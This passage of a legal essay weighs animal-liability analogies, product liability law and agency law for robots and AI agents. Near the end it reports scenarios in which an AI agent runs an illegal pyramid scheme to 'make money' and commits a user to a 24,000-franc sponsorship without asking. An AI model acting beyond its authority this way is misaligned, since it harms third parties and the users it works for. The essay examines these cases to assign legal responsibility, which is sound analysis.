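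Lior's footnotes cite page 1864 of the 2010 article for a comparison between unpredictable wild animals and more predictable robots, and page 1868 for classing robots as more or less dangerous according to the human needs they serve. A test based on needs would have trouble with some ordinary machines. A robotic vacuum cleaner and a robotic lawn mower both save their owner a chore, but the mower is more dangerous because it has a blade.

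Other writers made the comparison without citing either paper. In *Digital Analogues (Intro)*, Scherer (2016) suggests that American courts might liken an AI system to a corporation, an animal, an employee, a child or a prisoner. Scherer says courts might treat autonomous weapons like pet wolves, and systems that seem innocuous or have a proven safety record like Chihuahuas.

This is close to the 2010 distinction, but the safety record is an odd fit because a good record doesn't help a wolf's owner at all. A record might still be better evidence for robots than for wolves, since thousands of identical machines can build one up together, at least until a software update changes them. Scherer doesn't choose among the five candidates and expects the law to develop its own way of handling AI. Scherer's longer article, *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018), is filed under both animal law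 and agency law in its law school's repository. Lior cites it on when a dog's owner has to pay for a bite.

*Putting the Reins on Autonomous Vehicle Liability* treats horses as a better comparison for self-driving cars than the alternatives, which include elevators, autopilots and human drivers. Either a horse or a self-driving car can cause an accident that its rider never intended. But a horse's rider is in the saddle holding the reins, so the horse is a reasonable model for a car with an attentive person at the wheel and a poor one for an empty car or a household robot that leaves the yard by itself.

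### The objection that people make robots

In *Why Robots Should Not Be Treated Like Animals* (2018), Johnson and Verdicchio accept that robots and animals have a good deal in common. According to a summary by the University of Bergen, people can train both and grow attached to both, and both can help or harm people. The difference Johnson and Verdicchio stress most is that animals feel and suffer while robots are machines. This matters a great deal to whether robots deserve moral concern, which the article also discusses. It matters less to liability, because a tiger owner's liability for an attack isn't based on the tiger's capacity to suffer.

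On liability, Johnson and Verdicchio argue mainly from the different origins of animals and robots, in a passage Danaher quotes at length. An animal's owner trains something that nature supplied, whereas people make the whole robot. Engineers have "complete knowledge of the workings of the electronic circuitry", they write, and programmers wrote the software. Even when a robot can learn, designers set it up and trainers teach it. Johnson and Verdicchio agree with Schaerer and colleagues that the people behind a robot should answer for the harm it does. But they think negligence and strict liability are relevant to robots "simply because they are manufactured products with some degree of unpredictability", which makes the comparison with animals unnecessary.

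Danaher doubts that building a robot differs much from training an animal. People have bred domestic animals for many generations and may later engineer their genes, so a dog is partly a human product too. Robot designers also work with inherited materials and techniques for which no single person is responsible. Danaher concludes that the contrast between natural and artificial is a red herring. He is right that the line is blurred, but the law can work with a difference of degree. A robot company has more control than a breeder, who chooses the parents but can't be sure of the result. The company chooses the top speed, tests the brakes and can withdraw a bad design, which seems a good enough reason to expect more of it.

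Danaher also disputes the claim of complete knowledge. Large teams assemble robots from existing hardware and software, so probably nobody understands the whole machine, and some of the software is opaque even to experts. The criticism is fair, because an engineer can know every circuit in a robot and every line of its training code without knowing how the trained system will react to a child in a Halloween costume. But Johnson and Verdicchio's conclusion requires only that the manufacturer know far more than the owner and be able to find out more by testing.

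Danaher argues that knowledge alone does not create responsibility either. Biologists have mapped the genome and nervous system of *C. elegans*, a tiny roundworm, and nobody holds them responsible for what the worms do. But those biologists didn't design or sell the worms. A manufacturer that ships a robot it knows is faulty has done more than know about the fault, so the example shows only that responsibility requires something besides knowledge.

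Another dispute is about control. Owners could have much more control over their animals than the law requires. The neuroscientist José Delgado, for example, once stopped a charging bull in a bullring by radio, through electrodes he had implanted in its brain. Danaher thinks the law doesn't require such control mainly because the implants would be cruel. How much control people expect an owner to have thus depends partly on what they think they owe the animal. Danaher holds that a robot that behaves like a sentient animal should have the same moral status as one. If so, a remote stop button might be cruel to the robot too.

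If robots don't suffer, however, a legislature could require a stop button on every one of them. Danaher credits the analogy with bringing out this link between control and moral status. That seems right, but the requirement would give robot owners and manufacturers a duty that no dog owner has.

Johnson and Verdicchio don't settle the hardest case, whether a careful owner should pay. Calling a robot an unpredictable product doesn't answer this, and they name both negligence and strict liability without choosing between them. Animal law at least offers tests for choosing. Johnson and Verdicchio's objection also doesn't undermine the 2010 distinction. They describe it in a note, along with the suggested bans on dangerous robots, and don't argue against it. A legislature could ban robots with exposed blades from public parks because the blades are dangerous, without comparing robots to dogs.

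### Agents instead of animals

Apart from the difficulty of sorting AI systems into wild and domestic ones, Lior's main objection to the analogy is that animals and AI systems are unpredictable for different reasons. A dog surprises its owner because it has needs and desires of its own, whereas an AI system exists to do a job that people gave it, and others can take control of it, including its user, its manufacturer and a hacker. Lior therefore thinks animals, like children, are too independent to serve as a model.

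The point about hackers is strong because a robot, unlike a dog, can be taken over remotely. If someone hacks a home robot and steers it into a toddler, a court that follows the animal rules will look first at the owner, who may also be a victim of the hack.

Lior would instead apply the law of agency, under which a principal answers for an agent who acts on the principal's behalf. Lior observes that the animal rule already works in roughly this way, since the owner pays and the animal has no money. Agency law is more flexible because the principal needn't be the owner. The rental firm that sends a security robot to a mall could be the principal, and so perhaps could a company that keeps control of the robot through updates. Lior admits that somebody still has to decide which of them is the principal, but regards this as a manageable problem of the kind that any analogy brings.

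Lior also proposes that courts test any such analogy against the principles behind the law and against particular cases, and abandon it if its faults are too serious. Courts risk settling on a comparison early and keeping it after the technology has changed, as they did with early airplane accidents. The 2010 proposal is worth checking in this way because the typical home robot at the time was a vacuum cleaner.

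### Robots as products

Bertolini called the comparison with animals misleading in 2013, five years before Johnson and Verdicchio did. Bertolini's argument depends on what people mean when they call a robot autonomous. If they mean that it is conscious and has free will, the robot would be a moral agent and the law would have to change. If they mean only that it works without constant supervision, they are describing a control system, and that is no reason to change who is liable. Bertolini thinks the ability to learn makes no difference either, because a learning robot is either carrying out its program or using a freedom that its producer gave it. Bertolini therefore concludes that robots are objects and that the law on products applies to them.

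Bertolini also rejects the idea of one set of rules for all robots. The word covers vacuum cleaners, surgical machines and even software, and they have too little in common. This objection applies more to the 2009 rule than to the 2010 article, which at least divides robots into two classes. But a surgical robot and a self-driving truck might both count as dangerous and still need quite different rules.

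The Institute for Family Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood* (2026) likewise finds it more defensible to treat AI as a tool than as akin to an animal, because AI systems might otherwise gain legal personhood. Animal law gives little reason for that concern, since it has long made owners pay for harm their animals cause without making those animals legal persons.

Treating robots as products helps the victim only if product liability law works, and Bertolini concedes that it often doesn't. The European Union has since revised its Product Liability Directive. The new version, adopted in October 2024, expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product and treats the developer as a manufacturer. It exempts free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to write the directive into national law, and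 it covers products that reach the market after that date.

The biggest change for software makers is their liability for defects that arise after the sale. Under the older rules, a manufacturer could defend itself by showing that the defect had probably not existed when the product went on the market. The new directive removes that defense if the defect comes from software or an update under the manufacturer's control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. A company whose overnight update makes a home robot brake too late could therefore be liable for a defect that the robot did not have when it was sold. Courts must also consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it is defective.

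Injured people still have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. A court can order the company to disclose evidence. It can also presume a defect or the causal link if technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or the link is likely. By default, a manufacturer is still not liable if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defense. Bertolini had argued that the defense helps make product liability flexible enough for robots, but it may also defeat a claim by someone injured by a robot that learned something nobody expected.

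The directive doesn't govern the owner's liability. A French family and a British family with the same robot could still face different claims from their neighbors, and the animal analogy remains relevant to that part of the law.

### Making the manufacturer pay for what is left

Product liability, even in its revised form, leaves a victim without compensation if the owner was careful and the robot had no defect. In *Liability for robots I* and a companion paper, Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021) propose a rule that closes this gap. Operators and victims bear the losses that their own negligence causes, and the manufacturer bears all other losses.

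The economic argument for this rule is that the threat of a lawsuit can't make a robot more careful, so the law has to influence the people around it. Under the rule, operators and potential victims have a reason to take care, because they pay if they don't. The manufacturer has a reason to invest in safer robots, because it pays for the accidents that happen even when everyone else is careful.

In the case of the toddler in the neighbor's yard, an owner who left the gate open would pay, much as under the 2009 rule of negligent supervision. If the owner had shut the gate, the manufacturer would pay, and the parents wouldn't have to prove a defect. Guerra and colleagues thus keep roughly the duty that Schaerer and colleagues gave to owners, without needing to compare robots to dogs, and make the manufacturer pay when the owner has met that duty.

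The drawback, which worried Calo in 2009, is that lawsuits could scare investors away from robotics. Under this rule, manufacturers would be liable for every accident that nobody else caused by carelessness. They would presumably raise their prices, so robot buyers as a group would pay for the injuries. That seems fairer than leaving one injured child's family to pay, but it could make cheap and fairly harmless robots more expensive than they need to be if courts often struggle to determine who was careless.

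*Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) opposes strict liability for all harm done by AI, partly because the risks vary so much. An AI-enabled treadmill is less dangerous than an AI system that does demolition work. This supports sorting machines by risk before choosing a rule, as Kelley and colleagues did.

### AI agents in 2026

The most recent proposals concern AI agents, which have no body but can spend money, publish accusations and hire people. In one scenario from *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (April 2026), a user tells an agent to make lots of money. The agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme and recruits people through online job platforms to do the physical work. The user didn't intend a crime, the developer didn't foresee one, and the agent isn't a legal person.

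The paper's version of the Animals Act would treat the user as the agent's keeper. It suggests signs that an agent belongs to a dangerous "species": known criminal features, a lack of safeguards, or an open-source model that nobody has tested by trying to provoke harmful behavior. A regulator could check for such signs before anyone is hurt. This classification would resemble the 2010 article's distinction between dangerous and safe robots, although the paper cites neither that article nor its predecessor.

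The Animals Act is an awkward model, however, because it only makes keepers pay compensation, while *The AI Criminal Mastermind* is mainly about who is guilty of a crime. The law often makes people pay for damage they neither intended nor could have prevented, but convicting them for it is much harder to justify. The Dangerous Dogs Act would be a closer match because it creates criminal offenses. Under a similar law for AI agents, users would be guilty of running a prohibited kind of agent, or of letting an agent run out of control, rather than of the agent's crime.

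*Acting with AI* (Yao, June 2026) does not use the animal analogy and cites neither of the two papers. It assigns liability according to how the person and the agent were working together at the step that caused the harm. If the person controlled each step, the AI was a tool and ordinary product law applies. If the person followed the AI's advice, as lawyers did when they filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, liability depends on whether the system made its uncertainty clear and whether the person checked the advice.

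Often the person sets a goal and the agent chooses the means. Yao describes a man who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, or about $31,000. Yao compares him to someone who hires an independent contractor and is generally not liable for the contractor's methods. Unless the user had knowingly given the agent that authority, the developer may be liable instead, for building an agent that could commit so much money without asking.

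Finally, an agent may end up doing something unrelated to anything the user asked for. Yao compares this to an employee who abandons the job to do private business, which ends the employer's liability. The user is then not liable, and the developer is strictly liable for a defective design.

Yao's approach is nearly the reverse of the rule for animals. When a tiger escapes, its keeper is liable, and the escape is typically the reason for the claim. When an agent departs from its instructions, Yao releases the user from liability. The difference is easier to accept considering who could have prevented the harm. A developer can make an agent ask for confirmation before it spends a large sum or publishes an accusation, but a breeder can't build a similar safeguard into a dog. A tiger's owner can prevent an escape by building a better cage. For a home robot, the answer may depend on whether it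 got out because of an open gate or because of its software.

Yao's scheme also depends on a detailed log of what the user asked and what the agent did. Companies control these logs and may have reasons to keep poor ones, so Yao would let courts hold a missing or incomplete log against the company responsible for it. Animals have no such log, so after a dog bite the court has to rely on witnesses and the dog's reputation, and judge the dog mostly by its kind and its past. With a good log, a court could examine what the machine did in the particular case, and the machine's class would matter less.

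The same paper points to AB 316, a 2025 California law that stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on its autonomy as a defense in itself. Danaher found the animal analogy most useful against that defense, but lawyers in California can now cite the statute instead.
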